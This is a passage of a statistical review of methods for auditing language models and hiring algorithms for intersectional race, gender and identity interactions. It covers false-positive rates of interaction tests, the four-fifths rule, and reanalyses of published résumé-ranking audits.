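| Method | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute criterion, shuffle null | 100% | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
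| Single-attribute criterion, Freedman–Lane null | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| ADDIS | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

Changing the null alone eliminated nearly all of the criterion's false positives. ADDIS exceeded its 5% target here, but the estimate is imprecise (interval 4.7% to 24.4%). In a larger check, with 500 datasets for each of 22 combinations of model, answer format and method of generating data, ADDIS's rate was between 2.6% and 7.0%.

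Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of 84% with 32% is unfair. The planted interactions copied the gender identity and orientation cells that ADDIS had flagged in real answers, so they were of a kind that ADDIS detects well.

Another experiment shows where the advantage comes from by planting the same interaction in two directions, one along the cell's combined shift from the population average and one at a right angle to it.

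| Size and direction of the interaction | Found by the criterion, Freedman–Lane null | Found by ADDIS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 standard deviations, along the shift | 43% | 38% |
| 0.4 standard deviations, at a right angle | 0% | 53% |
| 0.8 standard deviations, along the shift | 93% | 90% |
| 0.8 standard deviations, at a right angle | 35% | 97% |

The repaired criterion is slightly better at finding interactions that push a cell farther from the average in the direction it already deviates, and much worse at finding the others. Rahul and colleagues argue that interactions at right angles to that direction are more common, because most directions in a space of nine traits are nearly perpendicular to any given one. This is true of random directions, but the directions of a model's interactions need not be random. In an audit that records a single score, right angles are impossible, and the repaired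 criterion mainly misses interactions that pull a cell back toward the average.

### Testing each question separately

A common alternative is to run a separate regression for each item, with an interaction term for the cell, and apply the Bonferroni correction across all cells and items. With ordinary standard errors, this method produced at least one false positive in every item-by-item dataset with no planted interaction. With HC3 robust standard errors, it did so in only 3.3% of them, compared with 4.7% for ADDIS.

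Ordinary standard errors assume that answers vary equally in every cell. Suppose a model gives almost every persona a 0 on some symptom, but its answers vary widely for poor personas. The regression estimates a single noise level for all personas, which is too low for the poor ones, so chance differences among them look significant. Robust standard errors let the noise differ between cells.

This mistake can greatly increase the number of false positives under the Bonferroni correction. Testing 738 cells on 82 items takes 60,516 tests, so an estimate must lie at least about 4.9 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the standard errors are 20% too small in half of the tests, the expected number of false positives rises from 0.05 to about 2.4.

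Robust per-item regression also finds more interactions than ADDIS when the whole interaction is in one item (97% compared with 53%). ADDIS measures one distance across all items, and a change in a single item has little effect on that distance. However, only 53% of the regression's flags were correct, compared with 98% for ADDIS. The regression also found more of the interactions that Rahul and colleagues planted in random directions across the items (84% compared with 56%, at one standard deviation). An auditor who cares about particular questions, such as whether a model recommends a loan, should therefore test those questions individually.

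### What rounding does to every method

Real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create interactions that the underlying scores do not have. Rahul and colleagues therefore repeated the benchmark with rounded answers, using planted interactions of two standard deviations. They ran the two slowest methods, MAIHDA and PERMANOVA, on only 30 datasets with no planted interactions, and the other methods on 150 such datasets. MAIHDA is the hierarchical model from the previous section. PERMANOVA is a permutation test for whether two attributes interact anywhere in their table, and it does not identify the cell.

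| Method | Datasets with a false flag | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDIS | 20.0% | 78% | 72% |
| Per-item regression, robust | 99.3% | 59% | 20% |
| Per-item regression, ordinary | 100% | 86% | 20% |
| MAIHDA | 96.7% | 76% | 28% |
| PERMANOVA | 73.3% | 73% | 2% |

The 20% comes from the main score, which does not count flags as false in the three or so cells per dataset that rounding alone moves far enough for ADDIS to detect. Counting those flags as false raises the figure to 40%. Under the study's preregistration, every flag in data with nothing planted is false, so Rahul and colleagues report both figures.

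This scoring also favors ADDIS over the other methods, because the exempt cells are the ones that ADDIS should detect. Per-item regression is more sensitive to a departure in a single item, so some of its "false" flags may be real departures that rounding created but ADDIS would miss. PERMANOVA's share of correct flags is low because, when it finds an interaction between two attributes, the benchmark counts every cell in their table as flagged.

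The benchmark tests MAIHDA on a task it was not designed for, limiting the family-wise error rate. In another simulation, Mahendran's *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* found MAIHDA to be the most accurate of several methods for estimating the outcomes of intersectional groups, especially in small samples.

On rounded answers, the single-attribute criterion with the Freedman–Lane null had the most accurate flags, with 98% correct. It is missing from the table because nobody had published it in that form. It raised a false flag in 5.3% of datasets and found 69% of the planted interactions. However, it achieved its accuracy by flagging few interactions, and it found only 5% of interactions of one standard deviation, compared with about 30% for ADDIS.

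ADDIS flagged cells more often in rounded data that closely copied the real audit. Depending on the model and the form of the answers, it flagged at least one cell in 18% to 100% of these datasets, counting every flag. When Rahul and colleagues kept the rounded noise but made the average answers exactly additive, the rate fell to 4.7%. The extra flags therefore came from real interactions in the recorded answers rather than errors in the test, but those interactions need not exist in any underlying judgment by the model.

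Auditors could avoid much of this problem by averaging over the probabilities of the possible answers, as Miller suggests for one-word replies, instead of recording one answer at temperature zero.

### What the test found in 14 models

In the 13 open models, ADDIS flagged an average of 22 of the 738 cells (3.0%) on scale scores and 55 (7.5%) on the separate items. For DeepSeek, it flagged 11 cells on scale scores and 56 on the separate items. The single-attribute criterion with the shuffle null flagged 52 cells per open model on scale scores, and ADDIS also flagged only about nine of these. Since the criterion flagged 66 cells per dataset when there were no interactions, a count of 52 is not evidence that a model has any.

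On scale scores, gender identity crossed with sexual orientation was the largest source of interactions in every model. Its 12 cells make up less than 2% of the cells tested but received a third of the flags. ADDIS flagged queer transgender people and heterosexual transgender people in all 13 open models, and queer men in 12. MAIHDA and per-item regression also found these three cells in at least 12 of the 13, so the result does not depend on the new test.

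A difference in one cell makes other cells depart from their additive predictions too, so the three cells are not separate discoveries. Suppose a model treats only queer transgender people differently, adding 1 point to their score. In a balanced table of three genders and four orientations, the regression attributes part of that point to being transgender and part to being queer. The queer transgender cell then departs from its additive prediction by only +0.50. The other three transgender cells depart by −0.17, the other two queer cells by −0.25, and the remaining six cells by +0.08.

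The real answers have a similar pattern. Queer transgender personas typically received extraversion scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than their labels predict, while scores were 0.13 lower for queer men and 0.10 lower for heterosexual transgender people. When Rahul and colleagues added a term for queer transgender people to the regression, the effect for queer men remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models. The effect for heterosexual transgender people remained significant, so the queer transgender group alone does not explain all the deviations.

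The effects are small on any single trait. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model scored queer transgender personas 0.28 points lower than predicted. ADDIS still detects the cell because small departures on many traits combine into a larger one. For example, departures of 0.1 standard deviations on nine traits give a distance of 0.3.

Contradictory personas complicate the other findings. The design assigns gender and orientation independently, so it includes men described as lesbians. ADDIS flagged that cell in 11 of the 13 open models on the separate items, but the models may have been reacting to the contradiction. None of the three main cells is contradictory, but a strong reaction to the contradictory cell also shifts the departures of the other cells for men and for lesbians, as in the example above.

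About half of all flagged cells replicated in the fresh sample described earlier, but both transgender cells replicated in all five models tested. When Rahul and colleagues reworded every prompt in two ways for 12 of the models, the presence of an interaction changed less than its direction. At least two of four key gender–orientation cells still interacted in 10 models under one rewording and in 8 under the other. But the number of models that gave queer transgender personas significantly less anxiety than predicted fell from 7 under the original wording to 5 and 1 under the rewordings. Claims that identities compound or cancel therefore need to be tested with more than one wording.

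### Counterfactual quartets

Rahul and colleagues tested caste and class with counterfactual quartets, the matched sets described earlier. Each quartet contains four versions of one persona: the original, one with only the first label changed, one with only the second changed, and one with both changed. For each trait, the difference of differences, averaged over many personas, shows whether the two labels interact.

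The table compares the caste–class contrast with two contrasts of gender and orientation. The last row is the reference pair, whose labels the researchers did not expect to interact. Each size is the median over the 13 open models, measured across all traits together.

| First label changed | Second label changed | Size of interaction | Models in which it clearly exceeds the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
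| Man to transgender person | Heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 |
| Man to woman | Heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 |
| Brahmin to Dalit | Rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 |
| Adult to senior citizen | Middle class to upper middle class | 0.47 | reference |

The first contrast confirms that the two labels themselves cause the interaction ADDIS flagged, at least in prompts with the original wording. The much smaller result for women suggests that the interaction is specific to the transgender label rather than common to any gender label combined with "queer".

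In the caste–class contrast, models tended to give poor working-class Dalits more conscientiousness, less extraversion and less neuroticism than the separate labels predict. Some models gave them more anxiety and depression than predicted, and others gave less.

Quartets test only the combinations an auditor chooses, so they cannot replace a search through hundreds of cells. They also need an appropriate rule for deciding what counts as an interaction. Rahul and colleagues applied the rule from HInter, the word-swapping tool, and it flagged all four contrasts in every model, including the reference.

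### Do models use both labels?

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) also compares simulated people with an additive prediction, but it appears to reach the opposite conclusion. To test whether language models can stand in for survey respondents, the researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how 1,000 Americans with one, two or three given characteristics would answer questions from 15 Pew surveys. They then compared the results with the answers of real people who had those characteristics.

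The study uses each model's errors to infer which characteristics the model used. Suppose a model makes one typical error when told that someone is Black and another when told that someone is a Republican. If it uses both facts about a Black Republican, its error should resemble the sum of the two errors, and if it ignores one fact, its error should resemble the error for the other alone. In 75% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the model, the error for a single characteristic was a closer match than the sum.

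That percentage means little by itself, because the single-characteristic explanation wins if either of two candidates fits well. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore ran the same contest on artificial cells with known answers, using noise measured from repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini. A single characteristic won 40.3% of contests when the simulated errors added and 84.3% when the simulated model used only one characteristic. GPT-4o-mini's figure of 78.4% is 87% of the way from 40.3% to 84.3%.

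Real people's answers were close to additive. In a similar contest based on how far each group's answers differ from the population's, the sum won 44.4% of the time for real groups, compared with 49.3% for artificial groups that were perfectly additive apart from sampling noise. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum won 9.3% of the time, compared with 29.7% for a perfectly additive model with the same noise. The analysis was exploratory and covered only American survey questions from 2017 to 2021. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered only two of the 15 surveys.

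These results are consistent with ADDIS flagging few cells, because the two studies measure an attribute's separate effect differently. Suppose a model's estimate moves by 20 points when the prompt gives only a person's party and by 10 points when it gives only race, but race has no effect when the prompt gives both. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compare prompts containing both labels with prompts containing one, so they would find a combined effect 10 points smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Rahul and colleagues give every persona all six labels. If race never affects the estimate in such prompts, it has no main effect, the additive prediction is correct, and ADDIS flags no interaction. It would flag one only if race affected the estimate for some parties and not for others.

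The comparison with single labels helps researchers check whether simulated respondents reflect everything in their descriptions. An auditor of a hiring system usually needs the other comparison, because every real applicant has both a race and a gender, and the auditor wants to know whether the effect of one depends on the other.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also nearly reported a false finding about rare combinations. Their models seemed worst at simulating unusual groups such as Republican atheists, for whom about 28% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real ones. But the surveys contain few Republican atheists, so the real figures are imprecise. Sampling error accounted for about 10 of the 28 percentage points, and the remaining 18 were below the average for more typical groups.

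## Selection-rate ratios and significance tests in hiring audits

Hiring audits usually compare groups by dividing one selection rate by another. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). If an employer interviews 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.76, which is below the threshold.

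The guidelines allow exceptions to the 0.8 threshold, so an auditor who checks only the ratio can misapply them. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger gap may not if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period or from similar employers.

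Courts use statistical tests to decide whether a challenged practice deserves further scrutiny. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out that developers now use the same tests as targets to optimize while building a model. A developer can then pass a significance test by evaluating the model on only a few people.

Federal agencies may stop using the rule. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027.

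### A ranker that chooses at random

The best-known use of the four-fifths rule on language models is a test that Bloomberg published in March 2024. Its reporters asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since replaced, to rank eight nearly identical résumés for a real job description. Each résumé carried a name typical of one of eight groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white men and women). The reporters drew on 100 names per group, assigned them to the résumés at random and shuffled the order. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each of four jobs and counted how often each group came first. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 favored some groups enough to "fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination", meaning the four-fifths rule.

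If a ranker ignores names and picks its top candidate at random from eight equally represented groups, each group should come first in about 125 of 1,000 rankings, with a standard deviation of about 10.5. The highest and lowest of the eight counts differ by about 32 on average. A typical result is therefore about 141 for the highest group and 109 for the lowest, a ratio of 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule.

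Under the normal approximation, the eight counts vary around their average like independent draws with a standard deviation of √125, or about 11.2. The lowest count falls below 80% of the highest, breaking the four-fifths rule, when the two differ by more than about 2.5 standard deviations. For eight draws, this happens about 65% of the time. The probability depends heavily on how many groups the auditor compares.

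| Groups compared in 1,000 rankings | Expected share of first places | Chance that a random ranker breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 50% | 0.04% |
| Four racial groups | 25% | 6% |
| Eight race–gender groups | 12.5% | 65% |

Crossing race with gender thus turns a fairly safe rule into one that an unbiased ranker usually fails. With 3,000 rankings, an unbiased ranker's chance of failing with eight groups would fall to about 5%. If the audit counted how often each group reached the top four instead of first place, that chance would be about one in 10,000 even with 1,000 rankings, because the ratio varies much less by chance when the selection rate is 50%.

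Bloomberg reported bias in seven of its eight combinations of job and model, all except retail managers ranked by GPT-4. Two unbiased models would break the rule in about five of the eight on average, and in seven or more about 17% of the time. The number of violations is therefore weak evidence of bias. Determining whether the size of the gaps is strong evidence requires a different test.

### The reanalysis of Bloomberg's numbers

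In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Aline Lerner, who runs the recruiting business interviewing.io, applied a chi-squared test to Bloomberg's published counts. The test squares the difference between each group's observed count and the expected 125, divides it by 125, and adds up the results for all eight groups. An unbiased ranker produces a total above 14.1 only 5% of the time. The p-values were as follows.

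| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | below 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| Software engineer | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| HR specialist | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Retail manager | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Two of the four GPT-3.5 results are significant, and both would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. None of the four GPT-4 results is significant, and combining them into one test gives a p-value of about 0.11.

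Lerner goes too far in treating each non-significant result as a finding of no bias, and concedes in a footnote that 10,000 rankings might have revealed some. If a model put one group first 11% of the time and split the remaining first places equally among the other seven, the chi-squared test would detect the difference in about 14% of experiments with 1,000 rankings and about 94% of those with 10,000.

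According to the same footnote, ChatGPT was less biased than human recruiters, because Black candidates lost 1.5 percentage points in Bloomberg's data and 2.1 points in a large study of real employers. But the two figures have different baselines, and the comparison reverses on the ratio scale if the 1.5 points are a loss from the 12.5% that each group would get by chance. The loss is then a 12% reduction for ChatGPT, compared with about 9% for the employers in that study, who called back about 24% of applicants.

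A more serious problem is that the p-values for software engineers conflict with Bloomberg's article, which reported that GPT ranked Black women first for that job only 11% of the time, 36% less often than the best-performing group. The best group's rate must then have been 11%/0.64, or about 17%. In 1,000 rankings, these rates give counts of about 110 and 172. The higher count is 4.5 standard deviations above the 125 expected from an unbiased ranker, although Lerner is right that such a ranker would often put some group first only 11% of the time. These two groups contribute 19.5 to the chi-squared statistic, and the other six raise it to at least 20.8, so the p-value is at most about 0.004. Even if Bloomberg's percentages were rounded as unfavorably as possible, the p-value would be about 0.035.

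Lerner's p-value of 0.47 requires a total of only about 6.6. Attributing Bloomberg's statement to GPT-4 doesn't resolve the conflict, because Lerner gives that p-value as 0.24 in the text and 0.17 in the table, and neither is significant. At least one of the published accounts must therefore contain an error or describe different data. The aggregated counts in the repository that accompanies the article, Bloomberg's *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024), would settle the question. Until someone reconciles the figures, neither the 36% gap nor the absence of a significant difference for software engineers is safe to cite.

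Neither analysis tested for an interaction. Lerner's table labels a significant result "racial bias", but a gender preference alone can produce one, because the null hypothesis is that all eight groups come first equally often. If a model put women of each race first 15% of the time and men of each race 10% of the time, the chi-squared total would be 40 and the ratio would be 0.67, with no effect of race. This matters for the HR result because Bloomberg found that GPT seldom ranked men first for that job. To find an interaction, an auditor would have to compare the eight counts with those predicted by adding separate race and gender effects.

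### Real applicants and altered applications

The audit of Texas teaching applications described earlier used both impact ratios and a correspondence experiment on the same 801 applicants, so the two methods can be compared directly. GPT-3.5 rated each real applicant from 1 to 5, and Gaebler and colleagues calculated what would happen if a school district selected everyone who scored at least 3, at least 4, or 5.

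The direction of the disparity depended on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 5, the model selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. At 4, it selected white applicants more often, and men and women at almost equal rates. At 3, which nearly everyone passed, all groups had similar selection rates.

The ratios at the highest cut-off are too imprecise to interpret. GPT-3.5 gave 23% of applicants a 5. If two groups of *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> people have the same true selection rate *p*, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of approximately

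√((1 − *p*)/*p* × (1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)).

The table applies this formula to the audit's group sizes. The last row assumes that the share of women was the same in every racial group.

| Comparison | Approximate number of people | 95% interval if the observed ratio is 1 | Chance of breaking the four-fifths rule if the true rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 537 and 264 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 10% |
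| Black and white | 360 and 312 | 0.76 to 1.32 | 11% |
| Hispanic and white | 80 and 312 | 0.64 to 1.57 | 33% |
| Hispanic men and white women | 26 and 209 | 0.47 to 2.11 | 56% |

An audit of 801 people therefore cannot distinguish equal treatment from a violation in any of these comparisons, and it is least informative about the crossed groups. Trying several cut-offs worsens this problem. The *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”* covers eleven models, almost all of which could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off. Claude Instant gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its ratio at that cut-off is zero.

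The correspondence experiment removes differences in qualifications and is also more precise because it produces more ratings. Eight versions of each application give 6,408 ratings per model, including 1,602 for Hispanic candidates, compared with 80 real Hispanic candidates. When asked, the models usually identified the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time.

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) reports that the models slightly favored women and non-white candidates. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that this comes from training intended to correct biases. The differences were at most about 0.2 standard deviations, which would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest changes at the highest cut-offs. With 6,408 ratings, the 95% interval for a gender difference has a margin of about ±0.05 standard deviations, or less because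 the versions are matched. For a comparison of two racial groups, the margin is about ±0.07.

Missing answers can bias such comparisons. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, gave no usable rating in 25.7% of cases, and this happened 6.3 percentage points (±1.1) more often for Asian candidates than for white ones. Most other models almost always gave a usable rating.

The experiment could also have tested for an interaction between race and gender, but its regression includes them only as separate terms. Ratings of the same application varied by about 0.5 points from run to run. If 0.5 is the standard deviation and the interaction is the same for every application, the design has about 80% power to detect a 0.1-point difference between the gender gap among Black candidates and the gender gap among white candidates.

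### Four million applications, one position at a time

The pymetrics study has far more data than either audit, but it concerns an algorithm that scores applicants' performance in games, not a language model. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.80, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported no disparity that would prompt scrutiny.

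Bommasani and colleagues object to combining selection rates across jobs, because US guidelines apply to each job separately. In their example, software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have equal overall rates while shutting one gender out of each job. They flagged a position if a group's selection rate was less than 0.8 times that of the most-selected group and the difference was statistically significant (a z-statistic of at least 1.96). Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 met both conditions.

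Chance could account for more of the 136 if the positions had few applicants. Suppose the software recommends Black and white applicants at the same underlying rate of 58%. In a position with 20 Black and 100 white applicants, the ratio falls below 0.8 about 16% of the time. Requiring statistical significance as well reduces this to about 2.5%. With 100 Black and 500 white applicants, both conditions are met about 1.3% of the time, and with 500 Black and 2,500 white applicants, almost never.

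If every position were small and white applicants were always the comparison group, chance would produce about 19 flags among the 772 positions. But the study compares Black applicants with whichever group did best, which makes a chance flag more likely. With four groups of equal size, the probability is about 6% per position, which would give about 48 flags. Both figures are overestimates because some positions are large, so chance can't explain most of the 136 flags.

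Flags on individual positions with few applicants are less reliable. A position qualified if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, however few of them were Black. Suppose the software rejected all three Black applicants to a position and recommended 8 of the 11 white ones. The z-statistic is 2.26, which counts as significant. But if 8 of these 14 people were recommended at random, all three Black applicants would be rejected 5.5% of the time, so an exact test would not flag the position.

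The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure left 82 positions flagged, the 10.62% cited at the start of this report. About four of the 82 should be false positives if the p-values are accurate. The p-values may be slightly too small, because the comparison group is chosen for its high selection rate. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected flags may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

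*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) refers in its headline to "over 25% of Black applicants", but the study's 25.87% is the share of applications from Black applicants that went to flagged positions. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is 30.70%.

### What happens to the ratio when groups are crossed

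An appendix to the pymetrics study also reports results for combinations of race and gender. The average ratio is 0.839 for Black applicants overall, but lower for both Black women (0.803) and Black men (0.808).

Ratios tend to fall when auditors divide four racial groups into eight race–gender groups, because the highest selection rate, which the other groups are compared with, tends to rise when there are more groups and each is smaller. The average ratio for white applicants also drops, from 0.962 to 0.908 for women and 0.922 for men. Dividing each Black group's ratio by the ratio for white applicants of the same gender gives 0.88 for both women and men, almost the same as the 0.87 for race alone.

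The study does not test for an interaction, but the overall selection rates allow a rough calculation.

| Recommended | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Black | 52.0% | 53.0% |

Black women do 1.0 point better than Black men, while white women do 0.1 points worse than white men. The difference of differences is 1.1 points in favor of Black women, or almost four standard errors if all the applications are independent. This is not good evidence of an interaction within positions, because Black women may apply to different jobs from Black men, and pooling positions can create such a pattern just as it can hide a racial disparity. An auditor would need to calculate the difference of differences within each position and average across positions.

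### Local Law 144 and its smallest categories

New York City is unusual in requiring figures for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The federal guidelines list the sexes, races and ethnic groups that an employer's records should cover, but do not require combinations. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, auditors cross two sexes with seven racial or ethnic categories to make 14 groups.

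For each group, the auditor calculates the selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most-selected group. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants. The employer must publish the ratios, the number of people in each group, and the number whose sex or race is unknown. The rule sets no minimum ratio and requires no confidence interval or significance test. It lets an employer use test data when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but doesn't define that phrase.

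The rule's own examples show that a ratio can mean little when the group is small. In one example with 2,571 applicants, Native American women are the only crossed group with a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women, for a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90.

In another example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Ten of the 14 groups defined by race and gender have ratios below 0.8, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Yet a chi-squared test of the whole table gives a p-value of about 0.53, so the results are consistent with scores that are unrelated to race or gender. Each ratio compares a group of 4 to 20 people with the highest rate, 75%, found among the 16 Hispanic men and the 4 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men.

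Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they justify the exclusion and still report the group's size and selection or scoring rate. This limit doesn't separate reliable ratios from unreliable ones. Each group of four people in the culture-fit example makes up 2.4% of the data, so an auditor cannot exclude it. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 could be excluded, although its selection rate would have a standard error of only about 1 percentage point. A limit based on the number of people, or on the width of the confidence interval, would avoid both problems.

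Bommasani and colleagues also criticize the city's guidance because it appears to combine data from different positions and employers, which can hide disparities within each job. But combining records increases the number of people in small groups, so an auditor has to choose between a precise figure for a mixture of jobs and a noisy one for a single job. A hierarchical model of the positions would be better than either.

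The published tables contain enough information to estimate an interaction, although the rule does not require one. In the example with 2,571 applicants, the tool selected 42.0% of Black men, 45.7% of Black women, 52.2% of white men and 51.2% of white women. The gender gap differs by 4.7 percentage points between Black and white applicants, with a 95% interval from −7.4 to 16.9. Even with 1,187 people in these four groups, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the tool selects Black women more or less often than the separate effects of race and gender would predict.

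## What résumé-scoring audits concluded, and from how much data

Auditors who write their own résumés can avoid the tiny groups that make real hiring records hard to interpret, but their conclusions still conflict. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2026) reported that bias in free chatbots takes "context-dependent and intersectional forms". *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that a model from 2023 favored white and male applicants, while later models favored Black and female applicants or neither. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found the largest effects for age. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five models estimated higher salaries for men than for women with the same work history.

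These four audits collected very different amounts of data. Most of the models they tested are older or smaller than the strongest ones now in use. Bone and colleagues tested each of their models before and after post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

| Audit | Models | Résumés | Names per race–gender group | Responses per model |
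|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webster | 13 versions of eight free chatbots, tested in 2025 | 3 | 4 first names | 234 |
| Gao and colleagues | 14, released 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 profiles for 6,006 job postings | Drawn from published lists | 48,048 on race, 96,096 on gender |
| Bone and colleagues | 10 open models, before and after post-training | 760 | 19 first names, 26 surnames | 121,600 per version |
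| Keita and colleagues | 5, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | 2,484 | At least 670 full names | 298,080 |

They also tested different things, and none of their headline results is a race–gender interaction.

| Audit | Main comparison | Safeguard against chance findings | Race–gender interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster | Each group with a nameless résumé | Bonferroni within each model | 39 tests, uncorrected |
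| Gao and colleagues | Black with white, men with women | Bonferroni across models | None reported |
| Bone and colleagues | Separate effects of race, gender and age | None for the interactions | 20 estimates in an appendix |
| Keita and colleagues | Men with women on the same résumé | 48 alternative analyses | Gender gap shown within each race |

### Three résumés and 39 interaction tests

Webster wrote one strong, one moderate and one weak résumé, for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rated each from 1 to 100. Only the name and email address changed between versions, to suggest a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman. A control version had no name.

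The paper's figures imply three different sample sizes. The method section describes 18 names submitted three times each, which gives nine ratings per group. The appendix lists 24 names, which would give 12. The degrees of freedom reported for the interaction tests imply 18.

Each group almost certainly received 12 ratings. With six control ratings, that gives 78 ratings per résumé and 234 per model, which matches the degrees of freedom in another of the paper's tests. The p-values of the interaction tests also fit 12 ratings per group. Between the first and third rounds, one chatbot's average rating of the finance résumé changed by 0.04 points, or one twenty-fourth of a point, which is too small a change for an average of 18 whole-number ratings.

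The main analysis compared each of the six groups with the control for three résumés and 13 models, making 234 comparisons. About 12 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The appendix lists at least 60, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But the six comparisons for each résumé and model all use the same six control ratings. If those ratings happen to be high, every group appears to be penalized. If ratings vary equally within every group, any two of the six comparisons have a correlation of about 0.67.

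Three models each rated all six groups significantly below the control on one résumé. For example, the faster version of Gemini rated the fraud résumé 8 to 24 points lower when it had a name. An unusual batch of control ratings or a general reaction to names could contribute to this pattern, but neither is an interaction between race and gender.

Webster applied the Bonferroni correction to the 18 comparisons within each model, for a threshold of 0.0028. This suits a claim about one chatbot, but across 13 independent models the probability of at least one false positive could still be as high as 49%. Correcting for the whole study would require a p-value below about 0.0002. The appendix gives its 14 strongest results only as "below 0.001", so readers cannot tell which would pass. In the text, Webster also counts results for Claude on the HR résumé and ChatGPT's slower version on the finance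 résumé as passing the Bonferroni correction, although the smallest p-values printed for them are 0.01 and 0.02.

Webster ran 39 tests for race–gender interactions, one for each pairing of model and résumé, without correcting for multiple comparisons. About two would be significant by chance, and Webster reports five. Two of the five must be errors, because Grok rated those résumés 92 every time, whatever the name, and ratings that never vary cannot show an interaction. Without those two tests, three of 37 are significant. If the tests were independent, at least three would be significant by chance about 28% of the time. The smallest p-value is 0.023, far above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0014.

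All three remaining results come from Gemini, but the affected group differs between its two versions. On the HR résumé, the faster version rated white men 9.5 points below white women, while the gap between men and women was less than 2 points for both Black and Hispanic candidates. The slower version instead rated Black men 8.4 points below Black women.

With 12 ratings per group, a comparison of two racial groups' gender gaps has 80% power only if the gaps differ by at least about 1.6 standard deviations. For the faster Gemini on the HR résumé, that is about 13 points, assuming its ratings vary as much as the control ratings did. These estimates are optimistic because each group's 12 ratings come from only four names. The study therefore had too little data to determine whether most of these chatbots had moderate race–gender interactions.

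### How a gap of six points became an effect of 6.9

In Webster's largest reported effect, Mistral's chatbot LeChat penalized white men applying for the HR job. The effect has a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups) of 6.9, compared with the 0.8 conventionally considered large.

LeChat gave the nameless résumé an average of 91.3 and the white men's versions 6.3 points less. The published figures are consistent with all 12 ratings for white men being exactly 85. The six ratings of the nameless résumé had a standard deviation of 1.6, so the pooled standard deviation is only about 0.91 points, and *d* is 6.3/0.91, or 6.9. Hispanic men's versions averaged 4.7 points less than the nameless résumé, but their ratings varied more, so their *d* is 2.0. Webster acknowledges that nearly constant ratings can inflate *d*. The difference in points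 is more informative here because employers would read the ratings directly.

Most of the white men's penalty can also be explained without an interaction. LeChat rated all six groups below the control, and men below women in each racial group. Adding the average effects of race and gender predicts a penalty of 5.8 points for white men, which differs from the observed penalty by half a point.

### The worst-treated group as evidence

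Several earlier audits described intersectional bias by identifying the group that fared worst, but that group differed between audits. An and colleagues (2025) had language models score about 361,000 résumés. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* that these models gave lower scores to Black men and overcorrected in favor of Black women.

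That pattern would be an interaction, because if the effects of race and gender were additive, being Black would lower scores by the same number of points for women and men. However, the summary gives only the direction of the effects and mentions no test of the interaction.

With 361,000 independent scores divided evenly among four groups, an auditor would have 80% power to detect an interaction of about 0.02 standard deviations. At that scale, the choice of names and the variety of the résumés matter more than the number of responses.

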